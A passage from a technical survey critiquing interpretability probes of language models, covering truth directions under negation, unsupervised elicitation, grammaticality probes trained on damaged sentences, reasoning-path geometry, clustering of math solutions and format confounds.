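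Neither score is easy to interpret by itself. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every statement has a polar consistency of zero, the same as a perfectly coherent probe. The contradiction index is also low when all four probabilities are low. In examples from Sadiekh and colleagues, a probe with no clear preference has an index of 0.13, lower than the 0.17 of a probe that separates the statements well.

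As a control, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed the two scores by about 0.3 on average, whereas the difference between negated and reworded pairs was below 0.1. The word "not" occurred about equally often in harmful and safe statements, so its presence alone could not separate them. The scores clearly depend on "not", but the control does not show that the models work out its effect on each sentence, because the strangeness of "ttt" could also have affected the scores. The analysis also required labels, since it included only cases in which the probe correctly told harmful from safe statements at least 62.5% of the time.

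### Whether a truth direction survives negation

A direction can appear to represent truth while ignoring negation. "Paris is in Australia" is false and "Paris is not in Australia" is true, but a probe that tracks the truth of the claim before negation will label both false. It will classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. Schouten and Bloem tested Llama-2 on sentences that place a city in the right or wrong country, with and without "not". The top direction of their eigenproblem separated true sentences from false ones, the second tracked the truth of the claim before negation, and the third marked the presence of "not".

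In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether stronger models represent truth more consistently across negation. They trained supervised probes on plain statements about six topics, including cities, animals and chemical symbols, and tested them on the negated versions. Because the probes were supervised, the results are evidence about the models and not about CCS. They measured AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 0 for a probe that scores every false statement above every true one.

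| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that earlier failures were due to the models, not the probes. However, they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low standard. They also probed each model at only one layer, and Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) show in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* that results depend heavily on the layer chosen. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a supervised probe trained on plain statements about cities was almost perfect on such statements from layer 4 onwards. On negated statements, its AUROC was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, meaning that it nearly always scored false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, it worked for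 both plain and negated statements.

Poulis and colleagues attribute this to two competing directions, one that ignores negation and one that takes it into account. At layer 7, the first accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and the second for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and in later layers the second accounted for more than the first. Bao and colleagues probed the 8B models at layers 12 and 13, close to this crossing point, so some of the differences between models in their table may reflect the choice of layer rather than the models' ability.

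When a contrast pair consists of a statement and its negation, the underlying claim is the same in both texts. A probe that responded only to that claim would therefore give both the same answer and incur a high loss. Training a supervised probe on plain statements alone does not penalize this behavior.

### Tests on harder data

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) apply consistency to the model's predictions instead of its vectors. Their method, internal coherence maximisation, searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others and no two labels contradict each other. On mathematics problems and common misconceptions, training a model on these labels worked as well as training it on gold labels.

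They also built a task on which the method should fail. The method had to choose the better of two poems, where "better" secretly meant the one that mentioned the sun, and it scored no higher than chance. No method could guess such a preference without being told, so the failure is not a defect of the search. But it confirms that a set of labels can be consistent without being the wanted one, and that the method depends on the wanted concept already being prominent in the model.

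Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested CCS, PCA and several other methods on three challenges, using data with properties that standard benchmarks lack. Some methods prompted the model without any gold labels. Others used gold labels from an easier task, such as comparing two numbers, in the hope that the result would carry over. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. No method was reliable on any of the challenges, even though Canavan and colleagues used labels to choose the layer and the "true" end of the unsupervised probes.

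The first challenge added a prominent distraction. The task was to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, after a note that attributed one of the two answers, chosen at random, to a professor. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered the accuracy of most methods by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, which fits the idea that more prominent distractions do more harm. Cluster-Norm did not appreciably improve CCS or PCA, possibly because the professor named a different number in each problem, so the texts in which the professor was right had no wording in common that could group them into a cluster.

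The methods did worse with natural distractions. Canavan and colleagues took political statements and asked whether each was factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When the question was about political leaning, the same methods answered correctly. On comments from news sites, when the question was only whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods detected toxicity at least as well as explicitness.

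The second challenge was unbalanced data. If every solution in the training set is wrong, then every text that calls a solution true is false, so normalisation should remove the difference in truth along with the difference in wording. Yet CCS and PCA did as well as with balanced data, or better, which Canavan and colleagues call surprising. This may be because some wrong solutions are more obviously wrong than others, which would leave some variation for the probe to detect. With only correct solutions, both methods did clearly worse, as expected.

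The imbalance hurt performance more when the task was to spot malicious sequences of computer commands and at least 99% of the training examples were harmless. Only one method, a supervised probe trained on number comparisons instead of the unbalanced data, exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but 0.67 on the smaller one.

The third challenge mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. A good method would give extreme scores to right and wrong solutions and middling ones to the opinions. To measure this, Canavan and colleagues mixed the two kinds of text equally and calculated

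relative confidence = ½ Var(mathematics scores) / Var(all scores).

This measure is close to 100% if the opinions all score in the middle, and 50% if both kinds of text have the same spread of scores. None of the methods without gold labels for the task itself reached 60%, even when they ranked the mathematical solutions well. CCS partly separated mathematics from politics instead of true from false.

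Canavan and colleagues also tried combining up to 256 directions, in case truth was among the less prominent ones. Separately, they added the labelled number comparisons when training CCS, so that the easier task would steer it away from distractions. Neither remedy worked consistently across the tests, although combined PCA directions were the only probes to favour factual accuracy over political leaning.

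## Grammaticality learned from artificially damaged sentences

A program can label sentences without knowing any grammar by damaging a copy of each sentence in ordinary text, then labelling the original "grammatical" and the copy "ungrammatical". Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, trained probes on such labels and tested them on sentences that linguists had written or judged. These labels specify which sentences belong to the same class, which the opposition between "yes" and "no" does not. The probe may, however, learn to recognise the damage instead of the grammar.

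### Making the bad sentences

Wang and colleagues took 50,000 sentences from the plain text of the Penn Treebank and from Project Gutenberg's books. Their program damaged each third of them in a different way:

| Damage | Original | Damaged copy |
|---|---|---|
| Insert 1–5 random words | Analysts agreed. | Democratization Analysts constructed agreed. |
| Delete 1–5 words | They allowed this country to be credible. | They allowed to be credible. |
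| Shuffle five neighbouring words | Have you been reading Spencer? | you reading Spencer Have been? |

Some of the labels are wrong, because deleting "red" from "the red car is big" leaves a grammatical sentence. As a check, the researchers had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, judge 5,000 originals and 5,000 damaged copies. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and 6.28% of the copies. These figures add up to exactly 100%, which would be an odd coincidence if the model judged every sentence separately. If it chose the better sentence of each pair, the check shows only that damage nearly always makes a sentence worse.

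The probes read six models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, all trained only to predict text. These models read from left to right, so Wang and colleagues used the vector of the last token, usually the full stop, which can reflect the whole sentence. The probe is linear, with weights w, and training on N sentences minimises

−(1/N) Σ log p(correct label of sentence i) + α‖w‖²,

where the second term keeps the weights small. They trained a probe on every layer with 80% of the sentences, then chose the layer and the value of α that best separated the other 20%. The best layer was the 10th of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B, the 11th of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B, the 8th of 26 in Gemma-2-2B and the 18th of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. In the two OLMo models it was the 14th and the 15th of 32. Choosing these settings took no gold labels, which sets the study apart from most unsupervised probing.

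### Ungrammatical or merely improbable

A language model already gives every sentence a probability, but an improbable sentence need not be ungrammatical. The linguist Noam Chomsky's example from 1957 is "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, explain the difference by supposing that a speaker has a message m and expresses it either correctly (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0). The probability of a sentence s is then

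P(s) = Σ_m Σ_g P(s | m, g) P(g | m) P(m).

With invented numbers, and counting only the likeliest message for each sentence:

| Sentence | Probability of the message | Factor for an error | Probability of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges. | 10⁻⁶ | 1 | 10⁻⁶ |
| The moon emerge. | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁹ |
| The moons emerge. | 10⁻¹⁰ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

The error makes the second sentence a thousand times less probable than the first. The third sentence is grammatical, but it is ten times less probable than the second because people rarely talk about several moons. GPT-2 also ranks the second sentence above the third.

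Probability is a fair guide to grammaticality only when comparing sentences with nearly the same meaning. Hu and colleagues found that models gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of matched pairs. When they pooled the sentences, the AUROC for telling grammatical from ungrammatical ones never exceeded 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, draw a harsher conclusion. They changed phrases such as "a glass of cold water" in three ways and measured how much each change lowered the probability in eight models. The ungrammatical "water cold" lowered it about as much as the strange but grammatical "cold tears", and "cold laptops" lowered it more than either. A probe would improve on these probabilities if it could distinguish bad grammar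 from strange content.

### Pairs that differ in one point of grammar

Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019) built the main test, *BLiMP*, from templates written by linguists. It has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, grouped into 12 grammatical phenomena. Each pair has a grammatical sentence and a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "These casseroles disgusts Kayla". A majority of 20 native speakers agreed with the intended answer for 96.4% of the pairs they checked, and individual speakers agreed 88.6% of the time.

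Wang and colleagues also used CoLA, a collection of examples from the linguistics literature. *Neural Network Acceptability Judgments* (2018) reports that CoLA mostly keeps the original authors' acceptability judgments. A third test, SyntaxGym, consists of constructed sentences in matched groups. The table gives the range over the six models, including the 95% confidence intervals. Probability here means the average log probability per token, which did better than the total log probability.

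| Test | Measure | Model's own probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLiMP | Pairs correct (%) | 75–80 | 80–88 |
| BLiMP, sentences pooled | AUROC | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA | AUROC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |
| SyntaxGym | AUROC | 0.49–0.56 | 0.55–0.71 |

The probe gains most where the sentences are unpaired, which is where probability should do badly. On pairs, the gain runs from about one point for OLMo-3-7B to 13 for Gemma-2-9B. It also varies by phenomenon. These are averages over the six models, in percent of pairs correct:

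| Phenomenon | Example of an error | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative polarity items | The truck has *ever* tipped over. | 70 | 88 |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't *boasting* Mark. | 70 | 83 |
| Subject–verb agreement | These casseroles *disgusts* Kayla. | 83 | 93 |
| Filler–gap dependencies | Brett knew *that* many waiters find. | 73 | 81 |
| Island effects | Which is John fixing *bikes*? | 69 | 76 |
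| Quantifiers | No boy knew *at most* six guys. | 70 | 75 |
| Control and raising | There was *unable* to be a fish escaping. | 78 | 83 |
| Irregular forms | Aaron *broken* the unicycle. | 93 | 97 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | Rachelle had bought that *chairs*. | 92 | 97 |
| Binding | Carlos said that Lori helped *himself*. | 79 | 81 |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted *herself*. | 99 | 95 |
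| Ellipsis | … and Stacey cleans a few *important*. | 85 | 75 |

In all six models, the probe did worse than probability on ellipsis (omitted words) and anaphor agreement (such as matching "themselves" to "girls"). With OLMo-3-7B, it did worse than probability on seven of the twelve phenomena, so its small overall lead comes from a few large gains.

### Probability and plausibility as rival explanations

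A damaged sentence is usually improbable as well, so the grammaticality probe might have learned a better estimate of probability. Wang and colleagues trained another linear probe to predict the average log probability of undamaged sentences from their vectors. Using only the last token's vector, this probe explained 51–68% of the variance in average log probability on the three English tests. The vectors therefore contain much of the information that the grammaticality probe would need to estimate probability.

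The probe's scores nevertheless followed probability only loosely. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two scores put the sentences in the same order, was 0.23–0.31 on BLiMP and 0.34–0.47 on CoLA. Giving the probe the log probability as an extra input did not consistently improve it. But an average over a long sentence hides a single very surprising word, and insertions create such words. A probe that responded to the most surprising word in a sentence could produce both results without representing grammar.

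Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, tested whether grammaticality can be separated from probability. Their probe is the average vector of grammatical sentences minus that of ungrammatical ones, computed from human-made contrasts. In one test, they took grammatical examples only from the least probable fifth of the sentences and ungrammatical examples only from the most probable fifth, so a probe for probability would have learned the wrong direction. Across 25 models, average accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points. This is the best evidence that the two properties are separable in the vectors, although it comes from a different kind of probe and human labels.

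Plausibility is the other rival. Wang and colleagues tried their probes on pairs such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", where both sentences are grammatical and one is less likely to be true. The probes did substantially worse than probability, as a probe for grammar should. Li and Kim found a small overlap. About 11% of their grammaticality probes also worked on contrasts such as plausibility and truth, compared with 56% on other grammatical contrasts. They then removed from each probe's direction θ the part that lay along a direction φ for such properties:

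θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / ‖φ‖²] φ.

This hardly affected how well the probes detected bad grammar. Removing the average direction of other grammaticality probes in the same way reduced the probes to chance performance.

### Marks left by the damage

The program leaves traces unrelated to grammar. It draws the inserted words from a list in which every word form appears once, so "Krenz" is as likely as "the", and a damaged sentence often contains an unexpectedly rare word. An insertion can also fall after the final full stop, and then the probe reads the vector of a stray word. A probe could score well on new damaged sentences by detecting these traces, much as other probes detect a prominent but irrelevant feature.

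They would be of little use on BLiMP, whose pairs have closely matched vocabulary and the same punctuation. The results by phenomenon also suggest that the probe does more than detect damage. It is right on 93% of subject–verb pairs, although none of the three procedures changes a word's ending. (Deletion can produce agreement errors by accident, for example by turning "one of the boys was late" into "the boys was late".) The probe is weak on ellipsis, even though the ellipsis example is a sentence with one word moved, which resembles shuffling.

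Wang and colleagues also trained probes in the opposite direction, on BLiMP, using the same layers, and ran them on the damaged text. The probes picked the original over its damaged copy 99% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.97–0.98. Their training data contained no traces of the program that damaged the text, so the damaged sentences must share something with BLiMP's errors. Transfer from damaged text to BLiMP is harder, probably because a sentence with five words missing is much further from good English than one with a wrong word ending.

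They may still share something simpler than grammar. Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, wrote a rule for each of BLiMP's 67 sets that ignores sentence structure, such as matching the verb to the first noun. The rules averaged 84.35%, about as high as the probes, and solved 14 sets perfectly. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, which uses one direction for all 67 sets and wasn't trained on BLiMP's answers. Even so, the rules' scores mean that 80–88% on BLiMP cannot establish that a model represents hierarchical structure. CoLA is a safer test in this respect because its sentences don't come from templates.

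An earlier study shows how much it can matter whether the test sentences resemble the damaged ones used in training. In *Unsupervised Parsing via Constituency Tests*, Cao, Kitaev and Klein (2020) trained all of RoBERTa to tell real sentences from damaged ones. It scored 0.21 on CoLA, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, against 0.73 for a version trained on the linguists' judgements. They then used both versions to find phrases by altering a sentence, for instance by replacing a string of words with "it", and judging whether the result was grammatical. The version trained on damaged sentences gave the better parser, by about six points. Cao and colleagues suggest that a failed replacement looks more like random damage than like a textbook example of an ungrammatical sentence.

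### English probes on other languages

Wang and colleagues also applied the probes trained on damaged English to six other languages, without further training. The table shows the weakest and the strongest of the four models they tried:

| Test | Measure | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | AUROC | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.83 |
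| Dutch | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| Dutch | Pairs correct (%) | 75 | 69 | 86 | 84 |
| Italian | AUROC | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| Russian | AUROC | 0.44 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| Japanese | AUROC | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Chinese | Pairs correct (%) | 59 | 63 | 62 | 75 |

English vocabulary cannot explain the gains in Russian or Chinese, but the small model's scores are close to chance. On Dutch pairs, probability scored higher than the probe in all four models.

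The highest AUROC, for Swedish, is the least informative. *ScandEval* (Nielsen, 2023) made that test set by deleting a word from a sentence or swapping two neighbouring words, which is nearly what Wang and colleagues' program does. A probe that recognised only deletions and altered word order could do well on it.

### What people contribute to the damage

No one labels the sentences by hand, but whoever designs the procedure has to know which changes will make a sentence ungrammatical. Shuffling five words nearly always does so in English, which marks subjects and objects by their position. In Latin, word endings do much of this marking, so many shuffled sentences would still be grammatical and would be labelled wrongly. Wang and colleagues took their three procedures from earlier studies and accepted some false labels. Nielsen tried to avoid false labels by testing which deletions and swaps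 reliably break a sentence and ruling out the others. For example, the program may not delete adjectives or determiners, or swap two words of the same class. These rules require gold part-of-speech tags, and therefore a treebank.

*DaLA* (Barmina, Norman and colleagues, 2025) uses even more linguistic knowledge. Its 14 procedures for damaging sentences imitate common errors listed by Danish language authorities, such as confusing the verbs *ligge* ("lie") and *lægge* ("lay"). Language models asked to judge the sentences scored about 6% lower on average, and up to 14.55% lower, than on Nielsen's Danish set. Scores on random deletions and swaps therefore overstate how well a model detects the mistakes people make.

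Most languages have no benchmark like BLiMP to test whether a probe has learned grammaticality or only how to detect the kind of damage it was trained on. The test sets that do exist may contain the same kind of damage. The Luxembourgish set in *ltzGLUE* (2026) consists of dictionary sentences with altered verb or adjective endings, two or three missing words, or a misspelling. A probe trained on deletions should be scored only on the sentences with altered endings.

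Some checks need no test set. A researcher could train the probe on insertions and deletions and test it on shuffled sentences, which keep exactly their original words. A researcher could also choose intact sentences that resemble the damaged ones. Roth and Çano (2021), in *Focused Contrastive Training for Test-based Constituency Analysis*, trained only on intact sentences that could have resulted from the alteration, and their parser improved consistently. Neither check shows that the probe would notice a natural error. Texts by language learners contain such errors, and *NoCoLA* (2023) uses them for Norwegian, but someone must first mark the mistakes.

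The most direct way to test the finished probe is to score it on a small set of sentence pairs judged by native speakers and used for nothing else. Warstadt and colleagues had speakers check five pairs from each of BLiMP's 67 sets, or 335 in all. With that many independent pairs, an accuracy of 80% would be uncertain by about four points either way.

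## Logical form, subject matter and format in reasoning models

A program can damage a sentence and label it ungrammatical, but forms of inference have to be labelled differently. One way is to write the same deduction about many subjects and see what the model's vectors have in common. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Geometry of Reasoning* to test whether models represent logical form separately from subject matter.

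GPT-5 wrote 30 abstract deductions of 8 to 16 steps, then rewrote each one on 20 topics in English, Chinese, German and Japanese. One deduction begins with A → B. Its weather version begins "If moisture converges over the city, then thunderclouds develop", and its finance version begins with a rule about when a firm can pay its interest. Each text's source deduction is used in place of a gold label.

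### From a text to a path

The model reads each text from the beginning, and the researchers average its last-layer vectors over the words of each step. These averages, y₁ to y_T, form a path with one point per step. Zhou and colleagues compared paths by their positions y_t, by the steps between them,

Δy_t = y_t − y_{t−1},

and by their curvature, which is 1/R, where R is the radius of the circle through three consecutive points. A sharp turn between short steps gives a small circle and a high curvature.

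They expected subject matter to determine where a path lies and logic to determine how it moves. Suppose a weather text follows the path (1, 0), (2, 0), (2, 1), and changing the topic to finance adds 10 to the second coordinate of each point, giving (1, 10), (2, 10), (2, 11). The first points of the two paths have a cosine similarity of 0.10. But both paths take the steps (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have a curvature of about 1.41. The steps match because subtracting neighbouring points removes anything the topic adds equally to all of them.

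The table gives the average similarity between texts for Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. Similarity is a cosine for positions and steps and a correlation for curvature. The last two columns are for texts with their sentences in random order.

| What the texts share | Positions | Steps | Curvature | Steps, shuffled | Curvature, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
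| Topic | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Language | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Positions vary mostly with language, while steps and curvature vary with the deduction. Results were similar in five other models of up to 8 billion parameters, where curvature correlations between texts that share a deduction were 0.46 to 0.58.

### Wording that repeats with the deduction

Texts that share a deduction also share much of their wording. In the published example, the first step is an "if … then" sentence in every version, the fourth is a plain statement, and the sixth refers back to steps [1] and [5]. The bracketed numbers remain in the German translation. If a model represented only the kind of sentence it was reading, its representations would therefore change in similar ways from step to step in all versions of a deduction. Shuffling the sentences destroys both this pattern and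 the logic, so the control cannot separate their effects.

A better test would change the logic but keep the same kinds of sentence. For example, swapping the second premise and the conclusion of "If A, then B; A; so B" gives the invalid argument "If A, then B; B; so A". If the paths of the valid and invalid versions differed consistently across topics, the kinds of sentence could not explain the difference.

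*Truth as a Trajectory* (2026) makes a different objection, that the analysis is largely theoretical and covers idealised deductions instead of the untidy text that models usually process. The models also only read these deductions and did not have to find a conclusion themselves.

Paths through text that a model writes itself raise a further problem because they vary greatly in length. In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) studied reasoning models, which learn to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. They measured directness, the distance between the ends of a path divided by its length. If every step had length 1 and a random direction, a path of T steps would typically end about √T from its start. Its directness would fall from about 0.10 after 100 steps to about 0.05 after 400, simply because the path was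 longer.

Harder problems lead to longer solutions, so their paths looked less direct. Gjølbye and colleagues corrected for this by removing the part of directness that length predicts. After this correction, harder programming problems had more direct paths in reasoning models, with a median correlation of 0.41 between difficulty and directness. The correlation was close to zero in comparable ordinary models. The two kinds of model hardly differed on logic puzzles. Without the correction, the comparison would have given the wrong sign for the reasoning models.

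### Clustering solutions to mathematics problems

Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026), in *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, looked for groups that nobody had defined in advance. Eight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved 3,800 problems from five collections, ranging from school arithmetic to competition mathematics. The researchers then fed each problem and the model's own solution back through the model and recorded three numbers for each part of the network:

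- the average size of its activations while processing the solution;
- their root mean square, which gives large activations more weight;
- the average size multiplied by ‖gradient‖ / ‖weights‖, where the gradient measures how much small changes to the weights would affect the probability of the solution's words.

Together these numbers form the solution's signature, which records how active each part of the model was but not the directions of its vectors. This may make topics harder to detect, since a geometry problem and an algebra problem could activate a layer equally strongly but in different directions. The result therefore doesn't show that the models' vectors as a whole are organised by approach.

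Goudarzi and colleagues scaled the signatures to equal length, compressed them to 20 dimensions, scaled them again and ran k-means. They did this separately for each model and collection, which gave 40 clusterings. They used no topic labels at this stage. They tried every number of clusters from 5 to 12 and kept the one with the highest silhouette score.

### Why the silhouette score always finds clusters

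The silhouette score measures whether points lie closer to their own cluster than to the next nearest one. For one point it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where a is the average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b is the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. A point alone in its cluster gets 0. The score of a clustering is the average over all its points.

Take four points on a line, at 0, 2, 10 and 12:

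| Clusters | Silhouette score |
|---|---|
| {0, 2} and {10, 12} | 0.80 |
| {0, 2}, {10} and {12} | 0.39 |
| {0, 10} and {2, 12} | −0.40 |

In the first clustering, the point at 0 has a = 2 and b = 11, so its score is 9/11 ≈ 0.82. The method correctly selects two clusters over three.

The silhouette score cannot be used to show that data has no clusters. It depends on the average distance from each point to the points in the nearest other cluster, so it is undefined when there is only one cluster. If a researcher tries several larger numbers of clusters, one of them will score highest even if the data has no separate groups. For example, four points at 0, 1, 2 and 3 are evenly spaced, yet splitting them in the middle gives a score of 0.47.

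Goudarzi and colleagues also did not test fewer than five clusters. All eight models had five clusters on the competition problems from the MATH collection, and the average over all 40 clusterings was 5.62. So many results at the minimum suggest that fewer clusters might have scored higher. They also used a single fixed seed for k-means, so the study does not show whether a different seed would produce the same clusters.

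### Three tests of the clusters

To test whether the clusters exist, the researchers compared each clustering with 200 random ones that had the same cluster sizes. The real clustering had the higher silhouette score in all 40 cases. However, k-means groups nearby points and a random division does not, so k-means should score higher even on data without clusters. For the four evenly spaced points, the k-means split scores 0.47, while the other two equal splits score −0.25 and −0.08. The average score in the study was 0.20. To show that this is higher than k-means would score on data without clusters, the study would need the control used for latent subclass learning, random points from a single normal distribution.

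The second test was whether the solutions in a cluster share an approach. Two language models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, judged this by reading the five solutions nearest the centre of each cluster and trying to name a specific approach that at least four of them followed. A name that merely repeated the topic did not count.

| Judge | Real clusters with a shared approach (%) | Mixed groups with a shared approach (%) |
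|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.3 | 11.2 |

One cluster contained problems from precalculus, geometry, algebra and number theory. All five solutions turned the conditions into equations, eliminated variables and solved what was left.

The mixed groups make the comparison too easy because they contained randomly chosen solutions from other clusters, while the real groups contained solutions that lay close together. If similar approaches produce similar signatures, any five close neighbours will tend to share an approach, even if the signatures vary continuously and k-means drew arbitrary boundaries between them. The judges' verdicts are therefore good evidence that distance between signatures reflects something about the solutions, but much weaker evidence that there are distinct types of approach. The judges also read the text, and no human checked whether they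 had recognised an approach or only similar phrasing.

Goudarzi and colleagues also clustered the same solutions by their words. In 81.8% of those clusters, more than 70% of the solutions had the same topic label, compared with 36.9% of the clusters from signatures, so the signatures don't simply reproduce the vocabulary. But they report no judges' ratings for the word clusters, so it is unclear whether signatures reveal approaches better than the text does.

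The third test held the problem constant. The researchers paraphrased each of 50 problems twice and also made 130 requests for the models to solve them by different approaches. These requests produced solutions in at least two clusters for 60–96% of the problems, depending on the model. Paraphrasing left 70–84% of solutions in the original cluster in seven models, but only 48% in Mistral-7B.

This is the best of the three tests, because topic cannot explain a change when the problem stays the same. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because one is a share of problems and the other is a share of single paraphrases. In Qwen2.5-14B, 78% of paraphrases stayed in the original cluster. If three requests for different approaches each independently had the same 78% chance of staying, all three would stay for about 47% of problems. The other 53% would count as shifted, which is not far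 below the 60% observed. In Ministral-8B, the same calculation gives about 45% shifted, against 94% observed, so the requested approach clearly matters in that model.

Length could still explain part of the change. Listing every case takes more words than applying a formula, and averaging over more words tends to change the size of the gradient. The researchers also formed new clusters from these solutions, so the test does not show that the clusters the judges had named respond to a requested approach.

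### When the label is also the data set

*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined a common way of probing for kinds of reasoning, in which a different benchmark represents each kind. The study used 250 questions each from LogiQA for deduction (drawing conclusions that must follow from the premises), the science benchmark ARC for induction (generalising from examples), and αNLI for abduction (looking for the best explanation). The benchmark's name served as the label for each question, so nobody annotated the questions individually.

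A linear probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B identified the kind of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Each kind of reasoning had its own benchmark, so the probe also identified the benchmark with 100% accuracy. The benchmarks differ in vocabulary, subject and layout, and αNLI has two answer options where the others have four. A classifier given only the number of options could be right two-thirds of the time by recognising every αNLI question and guessing between the other two kinds. Sahoo and colleagues report only 33.3% for this check, which is hard to explain.

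They then tried to remove the effect of format by using a regression to predict each vector from the benchmark's name, the number of options and the response's length, and subtracting the prediction. The probe's accuracy on the residuals was about 33.5%, and chance is 33.3%. They conclude that format accounts for the whole separation.

The conclusion goes too far, because the benchmark's name is also the reasoning label. Suppose a model represented the kind of reasoning, with averages of 1, 2 and 3 along some direction for the three benchmarks. Subtracting each benchmark's average would leave 0, 0 and 0, and a linear probe would fail in the same way. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that this subtraction may remove real information about reasoning and suggest leaving the benchmark's name out of the regression.

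The probe remained almost perfect when only LogiQA and ARC were used, which both have four options. The number of options therefore cannot fully explain the result, but differences in vocabulary and subject still could. A perfect score in this design is thus no evidence that a model has separate kinds of reasoning, though the experiment does not rule them out.

A better remedy is to vary format and label independently when collecting the data. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) did this for probes that distinguish test prompts from everyday ones. A standard probe classified 94.5% of everyday prompts as tests after the researchers rewrote them in a benchmark's format. Training on data in which format no longer predicted the label largely corrected the error.

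Format can matter even when the logic is identical. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Schema via Language Representation as the Next Frontier for LLM Intelligence*, wrote 100 problems about logic circuits in 15 equivalent ways and found that both accuracy and the models' internal features varied with the version. But a model's internal vectors can also contain some information that simple word counts do not. In *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026), probes for operations within a chain of reasoning had an AUROC 0.04 to 0.10 higher than classifiers that used only the words.

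### Changing a discovered direction

If a direction controls a kind of reasoning, changing the direction should change the reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, using a method called RISE. They split the solutions of a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, into steps, took one vector per step, and trained a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features on these vectors. Training needed no labels, but a different random seed might have produced different features.

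Labels came back when the researchers had to decide what the features meant. GPT-5 sorted the steps into reflection (checking earlier work), backtracking (switching to another approach) and other. Zhang and colleagues took the features that were most active during reflection, left out those that were also active during backtracking, and averaged the rest into one direction w of length 1. They then changed the model's vector h at each step to

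h′ = h − w(w·h) or h′ = h + w(w·h).

If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the first formula removes the component of h along w, giving (0, 4), and the second doubles it, giving (6, 4).

On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the model normally wrote 90.5 reflection steps. Removing the component reduced the number to 73.6, and doubling the component raised it to 131.0. Changes one and a half times as large gave 58.6 and 166.9 steps. The direction came from mathematics problems but also worked on science questions, where it lowered the number of reflection steps from 53.2 to 45.4 or raised it to 62.8.

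These graded effects are stronger evidence than a plot of clusters, because they show that the direction influences what the model writes. But Zhang and colleagues changed the final layer, which leads directly to the choice of the next word. The direction may simply make "Wait" more likely, and the model then writes a check because one usually follows "Wait". GPT-5's labels also matched a list of keywords such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" for more than 85% of steps, so they may largely track the same words.

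Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found this problem in other models and autoencoders. They selected features that were more active on reasoning than on ordinary text, then inserted a few words typical of reasoning into ordinary text. This activated 45–90% of the features, depending on the model, layer and data. For 248 of the remaining features, a language model wrote ordinary texts that activated the feature and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. None of the 248 met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. However, the criteria were strict, and the result does not rule out a representation of reasoning spread over many features.

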